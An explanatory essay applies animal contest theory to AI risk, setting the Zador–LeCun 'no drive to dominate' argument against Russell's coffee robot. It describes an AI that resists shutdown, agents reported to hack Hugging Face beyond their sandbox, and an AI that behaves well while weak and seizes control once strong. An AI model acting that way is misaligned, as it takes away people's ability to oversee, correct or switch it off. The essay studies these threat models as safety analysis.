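# What contest theory predicts when one side is vastly stronger

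## Animal contests, fighting ability and the argument about AI

During the autumn rut, red deer stags compete for groups of females, and many of these disputes end without a fight. The stags begin by roaring at each other. If neither leaves, they may walk up and down in parallel, and they lock antlers and push only if that also fails to settle the dispute. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, explain that the roar is a reliable sign of strength because a weak stag either cannot sound like a strong one or would lose too much by doing so. A challenger that hears a much stronger rival can therefore leave unhurt, and the rival keeps the females just by roaring.

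In biology, a contest is a dispute in which two sides want the same resource (a mate, a territory, food) and each chooses whether to fight, persist or give way. Contest theory is the part of evolutionary game theory that models those choices. Allen and Krofel (2017) note in *Resource Holding Potential* that contests frequently end when one animal withdraws or refuses to engage, and less often when one kills the other. The theory began as an attempt to explain that restraint. The same reasoning bears on whether an AI system far more capable than people would have any reason to attack them.

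### The basic concepts

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz held that animals limit their aggression to avoid endangering their species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed instead that restraint benefits the individual animal. They compared five simple rules of behaviour in a computer simulation and concluded that "retaliator", which displays harmlessly and fights dangerously only if its opponent does, would persist. Leimar and McNamara trace the idea to Cold War thinking about deterrence, which Price knew well. Other researchers soon questioned the simulation's numbers, and later work focused less on threats of retaliation and more on how much future reproduction a contestant stands to lose.

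What lasted from the 1973 paper was the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once the whole population uses it. Write W(T, S) for the reproductive success of a rare animal that plays T among animals that play S. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

- W(T, S) < W(S, S), so that T does worse from the start; or
- W(T, S) = W(S, S) and W(T, T) < W(S, T), so that T does equally well while it is rare but loses ground once its users begin to meet each other.

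If a strong animal spares a weak one at an ESS, it does so because no other behaviour would have served the strong animal better. The definition of an ESS does not refer to mercy or the good of the group.

The models also describe the stakes with two quantities, measured on the same scale (in biology, reproductive success). Resource value, V, is what winning the resource is worth to a contestant, and cost of injury, D, is what a contestant loses if it gets hurt. Escalation means moving from display or threat to a fight that can injure, and yielding means giving up the resource without such a fight.

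Geoff Parker added the other main quantity, fighting ability, in his 1974 paper "Assessment strategy and the evolution of fighting behaviour". It is a contestant's capacity to win an all-out fight. Parker called it resource-holding power, though most biologists now call it resource-holding potential, or RHP. It depends on body size, weapons, stamina and experience, and on group size in species that fight in groups.

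Parker wanted to keep fighting ability separate from motivation. Suppose a small male drives a larger one away from food. He may be a better fighter than he looks, or he may be hungrier, and an observer who records only who won cannot tell which. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the next contest, when both males have eaten. Fighting ability determines how fast each animal accumulates costs in a fight, while resource value (V) determines how much cost the prize is worth to it. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, therefore lists four variables for a contest between two animals: each opponent's fighting ability and each opponent's V. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, kept the same separation when they modelled unequal contests. Field evidence also supports it. Allen and Krofel report repeated tests in which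 the animal with the higher fighting ability lost because motivation, aggressiveness or prior ownership favoured its opponent.

Assessment is the gathering of information about one's own or an opponent's fighting ability, before or during a contest. Parker accepted the retaliator idea but argued that roaring and pushing in the harmless phase evolve because they show which side would win if the contest escalated. Dangerous fights should then occur mainly between closely matched opponents, where assessment is too imprecise to reveal a clear favourite. Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) contains the related result that selection favours short contests when opponents differ greatly in fighting ability.

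How animals assess fighting ability is less settled. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, distinguish self-assessment from mutual assessment. In self-assessment, each animal persists until it reaches its own cost threshold. In mutual assessment, an animal also gauges its rival and flees when it judges the rival stronger. In a lopsided contest, a weaker animal that assesses only itself may keep fighting longer than one that also assesses its rival.

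Here, one contestant vastly outmatches another when the probability x that it would win an escalated fight is close to 1 and both sides know it. At x = 0.99, the weaker side would win one fight in a hundred. Both sides must know because an advantage that the weaker side cannot detect gives it no reason to yield. The probability x describes only the likely result of a fight, so a vastly outmatched animal may still want the resource more than its opponent does.

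### The argument that a capable AI would not attack

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Primates make this mistake naturally, they wrote, because their ancestors used intelligence to rise in their groups and reproduce. They argued that intelligence is only a means to a goal and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, and had no need to develop one.

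Contest theory permits a further step, because it deals with animals that did evolve to compete. According to the review *Social behavior in farm animals*, information about an opponent's fighting ability can let animals enter only the contests they are likely to win, though gathering that information has its own cost. If even they fight selectively, a machine that reasons better might be more selective still. Set out as premises, the full reassurance runs like this:

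1. A drive to dominate comes from natural selection. Intelligence alone does not produce it.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they lack the drive unless people build it in.
3. Even animals that evolved to compete show conditional aggression: they fight or threaten only when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost.
4. A highly capable AI would weigh gains and costs at least as well as an animal does.
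5. Attacking people would be costly, because people can retaliate, and an AI could usually reach its goals in some other way.
6. So a highly capable AI would not attack people without good reason, and good reasons would be rare.

The claims about evolution are Zador and LeCun's own. Zador added the claim about retaliation shortly afterwards, in a public exchange about the article, and the claim about conditional aggression comes from contest theory. The list contains two reassurances. The first is that an AI would have no motive to fight, and the second is that a motive would not be enough because the AI would lose too much by fighting. If the first is wrong, the argument depends entirely on the second.

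That claim has a gap, because showing that natural selection can produce a survival instinct does not show that nothing else can produce the same behaviour. Zador and LeCun supported their view with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live largely alone; the females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking tracks testosterone more closely than intelligence. The comparison weakens the link between fighting and intelligence, but not the link between fighting and stakes. Males of both species fight over mating, so a high V explains the pattern about as well as a hormone does, and an AI system could face high stakes without any hormones.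 A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a forum post about a later statement of LeCun's view, similarly argued that even among animals, dominant behaviour is often a means to an end, such as a larger share of the food.

The premise that aggression is conditional is better supported. Male dung flies guard females that are laying eggs, and other males sometimes attack the guards. *Dung fly struggles*, by Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker, found that the attacker was almost always larger than the guard in the struggles it analysed. This is what one would expect of animals that choose their fights, but that choice does not protect a small guard from larger males. Most of the evidence also concerns rivals of the same species. Contests between species have been studied much less, and Allen and Krofel note that they more often end in a death.

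### The coffee robot

LeCun announced the article on Facebook, and a debate followed in the comments. A compilation, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), preserves it. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist shutdown, and would seek power, because both help it to make money. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. (The claim still has critics: Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats tales of AI with a will to survive as more revealing about people than about language models.)

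Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the objection in mathematical form using a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. A robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A human switches the robot off with probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, nothing can interrupt it, and it gets 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to reach this result.

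Zador disputed that pressing the button was the robot's best option. He argued that a robot short of omnipotence takes a considerable risk when it kills people, because they will retaliate or may have built "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. This objection adds one variable to Russell's model. Let r be the probability that retaliation stops the robot before it delivers the coffee. Pressing the button then yields 1 − r, which beats leaving the human alone only if r is smaller than p. So Zador's objection holds when retaliation is more likely than shutdown, and Russell's original result returns as r falls towards zero.

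Zador also argued that killing everyone would almost never be an omnipotent robot's best plan, because the robot would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot that can prevent anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. The force field would spare the humans' lives but take away their control of the machine, which in contest terms means the robot would take the disputed resource without escalating.

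Some of LeCun's replies concerned the robot's objective. He argued that its interest in self-preservation would vanish once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards or a way to add new ones. In other replies, he in effect denied that x would come close to 1. He wrote that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, much as people are vulnerable to viruses, and that a specialised machine built to neutralise it would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

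Russell answered the point about foolish designers by citing LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as the routine correction of an ordinary mistake. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, said the disagreement was about whether people can fix misaligned objectives, meaning ones that differ from what people intend. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell was not, given the stakes.

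### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not retracted the argument. In Perrigo's 2024 interview, *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he said that evolution hardwired the drive for domination into humans as a social species, and that the drive has no correlation with intelligence. Perrigo objected that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. A French article of October 2026, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, paraphrases him as holding much the same view. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he expects machines to match human intelligence in all domains eventually. He adds that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", because people will go on choosing what the systems work on.

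In his recent public remarks, LeCun puts more emphasis on the weakness of current systems. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes him as saying at Sciences Po in Paris in September that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that gradual progress rules out the sudden arrival of a superpowered system. These are reasons to think that a vast mismatch is far off, but they don't indicate how the stronger side would behave once it existed.

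His comment on a recent incident is harder to reconcile with the 2019 article. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed leaky "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". Agents that break into another company's systems while carrying out an assigned task, with no urge to dominate anyone, look much like Russell's coffee robot, though LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes.

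If an ordinary task can supply a motive, the reassurance has to rest on the dangers of fighting, and in Zador's version the main danger is retaliation. That risk is real for a robot that people can still overpower. It shrinks as x approaches 1, but p, the chance that people would otherwise switch the machine off, need not shrink with it. The reassurance may therefore not hold once retaliation is no longer a serious risk.

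## Why the weaker side yields and the stronger side pays little

Zador's answer to the coffee robot depended on how much retaliation would harm the robot. Contest theory can be used to calculate that harm, which changes sharply with how unequal the two sides are. Maynard Smith and Parker worked out the standard calculation for two animals of different sizes that both know which is larger.

### Two animals of different size

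Each animal has two options. It can escalate and keep fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them gets hurt, or it can display and retreat if the opponent escalates. An animal that escalates against a displaying opponent takes the resource, worth V, and the opponent gets nothing. If both display, each has an even chance of the resource, worth V/2. If both escalate, the larger animal wins with probability x and the loser pays D. A fight is therefore worth

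- Vx − D(1 − x) to the larger animal, and
- V(1 − x) − Dx to the smaller one.

Suppose the larger animal is going to escalate. The smaller one can retreat and get 0, or fight and get V(1 − x) − Dx. Retreating is better when the payoff from fighting is negative, which happens when D/V exceeds (1 − x)/x. Against an opponent that always retreats, the larger animal gets V by escalating and only V/2 by displaying. "Escalate if larger, retreat if smaller" is therefore an ESS, and a population that follows it has no fights. Both animals escalate only if D/V is below (1 − x)/x.

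The threshold is 0.67 at x = 0.6, 0.11 at x = 0.9 and 0.01 at x = 0.99. In a very one-sided contest, the smaller animal leaves even when the worst injury it could suffer would offset only about a hundredth of the prize's value. It would almost certainly lose, so its expected gain from fighting is too small to justify risking even a minor injury.

V is the difference between winning the resource and going without it. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gives the example of two birds disputing a territory too small for both. The loser will breed somewhere else, probably somewhere worse, so V is only the difference in value between the two sites. A contestant's outside option is what it can still have if it gives up the resource. A good outside option lowers V and makes yielding easier, but contestants with nothing to lose don't have one.

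A visible difference in size prevents many fights. If V = 10 and D = 20, and the two animals are the same size with nothing else to distinguish them, the ESS is for each to escalate with probability V/D, or one half. A quarter of contests then turn into fights, and the average payoff is 2.5. If one animal is visibly larger and the smaller one yields, there are no fights and the average payoff doubles to 5, with the larger animal getting 10 and the smaller getting 0. Maynard Smith and Parker could work with averages because they assumed that any strategy is played sometimes by the larger animal and sometimes by the smaller. An animal that is the smaller one in every contest it enters always gets 0.

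Maynard Smith and Parker proved that a mixture, in which each side escalates some of the time, is not stable once both can see the difference between them. At x = 0.6, with the same V and D, the only candidate has the larger animal escalating 38 percent of the time and the smaller one 71 percent. The smaller animal escalates more often because a mixture has to leave each animal indifferent between its options, and the larger animal is indifferent only when its opponent is more aggressive. A rare mutant that escalates when larger and retreats when smaller does as well against this mixture as the mixture does against itself. When two such mutants meet, they average 5, whereas an animal playing the mixture averages about 0.6 against a mutant, so the mutants spread and replace the mixture.

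### When the stronger side gives way

The model has a second solution, which Maynard Smith and Parker called paradoxical, in which the smaller animal always escalates and the larger one always retreats. The larger animal does better by retreating only if its expected payoff from fighting, Vx − D(1 − x), is negative. That requires D/V to exceed x/(1 − x).

With V = 10 and D = 20, D/V is 2. For these values, the table shows the two thresholds alongside what a fight would be worth to each animal.

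| x | Smaller yields if D/V exceeds | Larger can be deterred if D/V exceeds | Value of a fight to the larger | Value of a fight to the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.5 | −2 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | +7 | −17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | +9.7 | −19.7 |

At x = 0.6 the larger animal would win most fights but would still be worse off on average for fighting, because it would lose 20 through injury four times in ten and gain a prize of only 10 the other six. A small opponent that is determined to fight can therefore hold the resource. At x = 0.9 the injury is just as bad, but the larger animal suffers it only one time in ten, so a fight is worth 7 to it on average and the risk of injury no longer deters it. To restore the deterrent, D would have to rise above 90, and at x = 0.99 above 990, which is 99 times the value of the prize.

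The calculation is the same as in the coffee robot argument, with 1 − x replacing the chance that retaliation succeeds. The smaller side can be as determined at x = 0.99 as at x = 0.6, but at 0.99 it can't impose a large enough loss on the stronger side.

Paradoxical conventions are probably uncommon, even near parity. Wherever one is possible, the ordinary convention is possible too, and a population is more likely to arrive at the ordinary one. If animals start out ignoring size and escalate half the time, then at x = 0.6 escalating is worth 1.5 more than displaying for the larger animal and 1.5 less for the smaller one, so selection pushes each towards its usual role. Maynard Smith and Parker proved a similar result for contests in which the two sides value the resource differently. They thought paradoxical conventions were unlikely in nature but did not rule them out. The University of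 Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider whose owners give way to intruders, but that convention depends on ownership, so it is weak evidence about the effects of strength.

A more serious limitation is that the model assumes only the loser of a fight gets hurt. *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap, 2014) uses a different rule, under which both sides bear the same cost, C, whoever wins. Under that rule, even a contestant certain to win suffers a net loss by fighting if C is greater than V. A weaker side that could reliably impose such a cost would therefore keep some power to deter, however small its chance of winning. The prediction that the deterrent disappears as x approaches 1 thus depends on the assumption that winners come away unhurt.

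### What the contestants know

So far both animals have known which is larger. Maynard Smith and Parker also considered a population with two equally common sizes, in which each animal must guess whether its opponent is smaller, equal or larger. A guess is right two times in three. An animal may mistake a larger opponent for an equal one, but never for a smaller one.

When large animals always beat small ones, the ordinary convention of escalating against opponents that seem smaller and giving way to those that seem larger survives these mistakes as long as D/V is between about 0.2 and 18. When an opponent seems equal in size, animals always escalate if D/V is below 1, sometimes escalate if it is between 1 and about 2.7, and never escalate if it is higher.

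When animals sometimes misjudge each other's size, the formulas imply that about 5 percent of contests between a large and a small animal escalate at D/V = 2, compared with none when both sides see the difference perfectly. The share rises to about 11 percent if large animals win only two fights in three (x = 2/3). A greater size advantage therefore reduces fighting even among animals that often misjudge each other. It also rules out the paradoxical convention, which is possible at x = 2/3 (for D/V between 2.3 and 18) but not at x = 1.

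Maynard Smith and Parker found that horn size can settle contests between rams without fights even if it is a poor guide to who would win. If the rams can compare horns accurately, both agree on which of them should yield. They may fight, however, if they misjudge the horns and each concludes that his are bigger. Maynard Smith and Parker cite an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies that shows the same effect with ownership in place of size. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When he released both there on the same day, each with a claim to be the resident, they fought a long and damaging contest.

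Animals can gain by faking a cue that settles contests. A mane or a crest, for example, can make an animal look larger without making it better at fighting. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, an animal that looks larger than it is, but behaves according to its true size, can always spread through a population that cannot detect the bluff, because its opponents retreat whenever it is willing to escalate. Selection then favours animals that can detect the bluff, although bluffing can persist where injuries are serious. Whether an animal yields therefore depends on the apparent mismatch, which may differ from the real one.

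Often the two sides know little at the start about which of them is stronger and have to find out by competing. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads in rounds. The stronger ram wins each round with the same probability x, but at first neither ram knows which it is. The prize is worth 10. Losing the first round subtracts 1, and the amount doubles each time, to 2, 4, 8 and 16. After each loss a ram decides whether to go on. The stable behaviour changes with x as follows.

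| Stronger ram's chance of winning a round | When rams give up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% after the first lost round, 72% after the fourth |
| 0.6 | 14% after the first, 17% after the second, 69% after the fourth |
| 0.65 | 37% after the second, 5% after the third, 59% after the fourth |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | all after the third |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | all after the second |
| 0.95 to 1 | all after the first |

When two rams are equally strong, the one that loses a round does so by bad luck and learns nothing about which is stronger, so most losers keep fighting. A ram that loses four rounds in a row has spent 15 for a chance at a prize worth 10. At x = 0.95, losing one round is nearly proof of being weaker, so every loser stops after that round, having spent 1.

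In that last case, the weaker ram still averages a small loss of 0.45, because it wins the opening round one time in twenty and otherwise loses 1. The stronger ram averages 9.45. The weaker ram would have done better to stay away, but it could not know that until it had lost a round.

### Waiting each other out

In a war of attrition, two animals display to each other without risk of injury. Both lose time and energy until one leaves, and the one that leaves first loses the contest. Here too, a visible difference between the two sides prevents most of the waste.

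Between identical contestants, no fixed waiting time is stable, because an animal that stayed a moment longer than everyone else would win every contest. Maynard Smith showed that the stable behaviour is random, with the probability that an animal is willing to spend more than m before leaving equal to e^(−m/V), where V is the value of the prize. Each contestant then spends V/2 on average, so together they use up the prize's entire value. Each wins half the time, so its expected gain is zero.

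If both contestants can see a difference between them, they can use it to settle the contest, even if it has nothing to do with strength. For example, the rule "stay as long as it takes if you were first, leave at once if you were second" is stable, and contests under it end immediately, without either side wasting time or effort.

When the sides differ in both strength and how much they want the resource, both differences matter. Hammerstein and Parker addressed this case in *The asymmetric war of attrition* (1981), and Parker credits their 1982 version with establishing the answer as an ESS. Let V be the value a contestant places on the resource and K the rate at which its losses accumulate, which is lower for a better fighter. The side with the higher V/K should persist and the other should withdraw. Suppose one animal values a carcass at 10 and loses 1 a minute in the dispute, while its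 rival values the carcass at 30 and loses 6 a minute. The first could stay for ten minutes before its losses exceeded the carcass's value, and the second for only five. The rival should therefore leave even though it values the carcass three times as much, and it would have to value it at more than 60 to reverse the result. In this model, extreme motivation can make up for weakness, but it has to grow in proportion to the mismatch.

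The opposite rule, in which the stronger side yields, can also be stable. If the weaker side will stay forever and the stronger side always leaves at once, neither gains by changing its behaviour. The weaker side never has to carry out its threat because the stronger side never tests it. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein called what an animal would do if it came to a fight its "reserve strategy", and pointed out that selection cannot act on behaviour that never occurs. But if animals occasionally fight by mistake when they should have retreated, their opponents do have to carry out their threats, and selection adjusts those threats to the amount of fighting that is worthwhile. Only the ordinary rule, in which the weaker side yields, then remains stable.

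The same difficulty arises when each side knows how much it wants the prize but not how much its opponent does. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, showed that such contests have a continuum of equilibria. In some of them, one recognisable class of contestants (older animals, say) is very aggressive and the other very passive, although the two classes have the same strength and needs. Even then, the passive class sometimes mounts a serious challenge. Nalebuff and Riley suggested allowing a small probability that an animal, once engaged, becomes enraged and never gives in, which leaves a single equilibrium.

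Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, asked which side gives way in that single equilibrium. He tried three changes to the game that discourage planning to stay forever: a small chance that a contestant is unable to quit, a rule that sometimes charges the winner for time it was prepared to stay but did not need to, and a distant deadline. In all three versions, as the change shrinks towards nothing, the side that looks weaker beforehand leaves at the very start, even when it in fact wants the prize more. With a larger change, it leaves quickly instead of instantly, and sides that look almost equal do fight.

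In Myatt's *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), perceived strength means beliefs about how much a contestant values the prize relative to its costs. The upper end of those beliefs matters most. Uncertainty about a contestant tends to make it stronger, because opponents want to avoid a rival that might turn out to be extraordinarily persistent. In this model, agreement about which side is stronger is enough for a quick surrender, even without a vast mismatch.

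### Finding out by fighting

In Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's sequential assessment game, published in 1983, two animals repeatedly push, wrestle or display, and each bout gives both of them a noisy impression of which is stronger. An animal gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker one.

Mismatches end early because averaging over bouts reveals a large difference sooner than a small one. If random error in each bout stays the same, the number of bouts needed to detect a difference falls with the square of that difference, so a difference ten times as large needs about a hundredth as many. This rule of thumb leaves out the costs that Enquist and Leimar's contestants also weigh, but it agrees in direction with their results. The University of Maryland's teaching summary *Sequential assessment* agrees with Parker's earlier account that close matches produce the worst fights,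 and adds that fights last longer as the resource becomes more valuable. Some field tests support the effect of close matching, though American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes damselflies that do not fit.

The war of attrition and the sequential assessment game both predict a short contest when one side is much stronger, but they differ on why and on how short. In the asymmetric war of attrition, if the contestants know their roles, the weaker side gives up before the contest starts. In the sequential assessment game, contestants learn their relative strength by fighting, so even a contestant with no chance of winning may need a bout or two to find that out.

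Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap modeled contests in which assessing an opponent's strength takes effort. In their model a strong animal always beats a weak one, and an animal that makes no effort to assess its opponent guesses from how common each type is. If 70 percent of the population is weak, a weak animal will mistake a strong opponent for a weak one 70 percent of the time. Effort reduces this error exponentially but never to zero. A trial of strength also informs both animals, so a weak animal that tests its rival may reveal its own weakness. Some weak animals may do better by remaining ignorant and hiding their weakness, although they will occasionally enter fights they cannot win.

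### Spending to win

Economists often treat a contest as spending on lobbying, lawsuits, research or arms. In the model named after Gordon Tullock, each side chooses an amount of effort, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Both sides always make some effort, so the model predicts how much each side makes rather than when one surrenders.

Let the prize be worth 100. The stronger side makes an effort s at a cost of 1 per unit, and the weaker side an effort w at a cost of k per unit. The stronger side chooses s to maximise 100s/(s + w) − s, while the weaker side chooses w to maximise 100w/(s + w) − kw. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

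100w/(s + w)² = 1 and 100s/(s + w)² = k.

Dividing one equation by the other gives s = kw, where s is the stronger side's spending and kw is the weaker side's. The two therefore spend the same amount, but the stronger side gets k times as much effort for its money. Each spends 100k/(1 + k)², and the stronger side wins with probability k/(1 + k).

| Weaker side's unit cost (k) | Each side spends | Stronger side wins | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets |
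|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 91% | 83 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99% | 98 | 0.01 |

Two equal opponents together spend effort worth half the prize. When effort costs one side a hundred times as much as the other, the total falls to about 2 percent. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker side gets so little for each unit of effort that it cuts back, and the stronger side can then cut back too and still be almost sure of winning. The weaker side never stops entirely, because if it did, the stronger side would spend next to nothing, and a tiny effort would then have a real chance.

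The strength of the effect depends on the costs. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), a model with costs that rise ever more steeply gives odds of only ten to one for a hundredfold disadvantage, because large efforts become expensive even for the favourite. Each side then spends about 4 percent of the prize instead of 1 percent. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in the classic Tullock contest with linear costs, the share of the prize that contestants spend does not depend on its value, so the figures in the table hold for a prize of any size. With a different rule for picking winners and rising costs, a large enough prize can lead contestants to spend more in total than it is worth.

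Contests fought over several battles follow a similar pattern. According to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), expected total effort stays below the value of the prize in any nontrivial contest of the kind it covers. The guaranteed gap between effort and prize narrows as the minimum number of battles needed to win increases.

People who run contests often see discouragement as a problem because they want contestants to exert effort. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies how to design prizes for two rivals with unequal costs who compete on several fronts at once. If the organiser may treat the rivals differently, the rule that draws out the most effort gives the weaker one a head start, although in some cases the best head start is zero. A manager can use head starts to keep salespeople competing, but two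 animals at a carcass have no one to do this, so the weaker one eats less.

### Fights, costs and losses

"Little fighting" can mean, among other things, that fights are rare, that the stronger side expends little, or that the weaker side loses little. These models let us separate the three. In a mismatch, the frequency of fights and each side's losses don't all rise and fall together, even though wars are usually bad for everyone in them.

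When the two animals with V = 10 and D = 20 are equal and nothing distinguishes them, a quarter of their contests become fights, each animal loses an average of 2.5 to injuries, and each gets the resource half the time. When one is visibly larger and wins nine fights in ten, there are no fights, the larger animal loses nothing, and the smaller one never gets the resource. In the Tullock contest, the stronger side's spending drops from 25 to 1 as the weaker side's chance of the prize drops from 50 percent to 1 percent. In both models, conflict and the stronger side's losses fall as its chance of the prize rises, because the weaker side puts up little or no resistance.

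At x = 0.9, the smaller animal yields because a fight would be worth −17 to it and retreat is worth 0. It is still worse off than it would be against an equal opponent, where it would average 2.5 after accounting for injuries. The mismatch therefore lowers its payoff by 2.5 even though there is no fight, and a count of fights would show neither this loss nor the 17 it saves by retreating.

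## The case that conditional aggression gives little reassurance

A large animal that takes a carcass without a fight stayed peaceful only because its rival left. The pessimistic argument about AI applies that observation to a contestant that keeps getting stronger:

1. In the models, a contestant holds back from a fight only when it expects to lose more by fighting than it would gain.
2. Most of what it could lose is harm that its opponent is able to do to it.
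3. As a contestant becomes more capable, its opponents can do it less harm.
4. So a contestant that never changes its rule of conduct will take more as it grows stronger.
5. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when strong.

Capability in the third step means fighting ability, so the argument covers only improvements that leave people less able to stop or hurt the AI. Getting better at proving theorems, for example, does not by itself make an AI harder to switch off.

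### The same rule at different strengths

Suppose an agent fights whenever it expects to gain from fighting, and let q be its own chance of winning, whether or not it is the stronger side. With the values used earlier, V = 10 and D = 20, it expects to gain once q exceeds two thirds. The agent therefore leaves a determined opponent alone at q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 but attacks it at q = 0.7, even though its goals and its rule have not changed.

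AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, describes a similar progression in an AI that has worked out that controlling the world would serve its aims. The AI might obey people while it is weak, trade with them when the two sides are roughly equal, and try to seize control once it is capable enough. Someone who watched only the earlier stages would see an obedient assistant and later a reliable business partner.

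An observer may learn very little from those stages. Suppose the observer thinks a well-behaved AI is equally likely to care about people or to be waiting for better odds. Either kind of AI behaves well while q is low, so a thousand peaceful encounters are equally likely under both explanations. By Bayes' rule, the observer should still put the chances at fifty-fifty afterwards. The record does rule out an AI that attacks whatever the odds, but such an AI's aggression would not be conditional.

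A peaceful record is more informative if the waiting AI sometimes misjudges its chances. If it attacks too early in 1 percent of encounters, it has only about a 5 percent chance of staying peaceful through 300 of them. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that the AI cares can then be about 95 percent confident after seeing 300 peaceful encounters, assuming that a caring AI never attacks. If the waiting AI errs only once in ten thousand encounters, the same record raises the observer's confidence only to 51 percent. An AI with better judgement is therefore harder to assess from its behaviour, even though it is the kind people most need to assess.

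Parker and Rubenstein pointed out that natural selection cannot act on a reserve strategy that an animal never uses. Similarly, training that rewards or penalises an AI for what it does while weak puts no direct pressure on what it would do if it could win. Habits the AI learned early might still carry over. The contest models can't settle whether they would, because they include contestants' payoffs but not their habits.

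Contests that a weak AI can already win would provide better evidence. Such an AI may be able to take a small sum from an account it believes nobody monitors, and in that contest q is close to 1. If it leaves the money alone, fear of the account's owner does not explain its restraint. But a small sum is only weakly tempting, and an AI that suspects a test will estimate a lower chance of getting away with the money than its testers intended.

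### Weighing conflict against cooperation

The agent in the example above gets nothing if it leaves its opponent alone, but an AI that works with people would usually get something from the arrangement and would risk losing it by attacking. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, centred his analysis on this comparison. Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to acquire resources and protect themselves, an early version of instrumental convergence. Shulman asked when such drives would lead an AI into conflict with people.

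His answer depends on how much the AI expects to get from cooperating, from attacking successfully, and from attacking and failing. Call these c, s and f. The AI does better by attacking when qs + (1 − q)f is greater than c, which means when

q > (c − f)/(s − f).

If an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 60, it needs a better than 60 percent chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile. Shulman concluded that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less dangerous than analyses of very powerful AIs suggest. Its attack might fail, and that risk also gives it less reason to attack.

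That reason for caution does not last if the AI keeps gaining strength. At q = 0.99, the same AI attacks unless cooperation gives it at least 99 percent of what it would get by winning. In contest theory, c is the AI's outside option, and to keep the AI peaceful, c must increase as its chance of success increases.

Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the danger if people cannot build robustly safe AI. They could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and they could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a threatening system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. An AI that wants one well-maintained data centre, and already has it for good, would gain nothing from conquest. Its c equals s, so no amount of strength makes an attack worthwhile. If any gap remains, however, an attack is worthwhile at some value of q.

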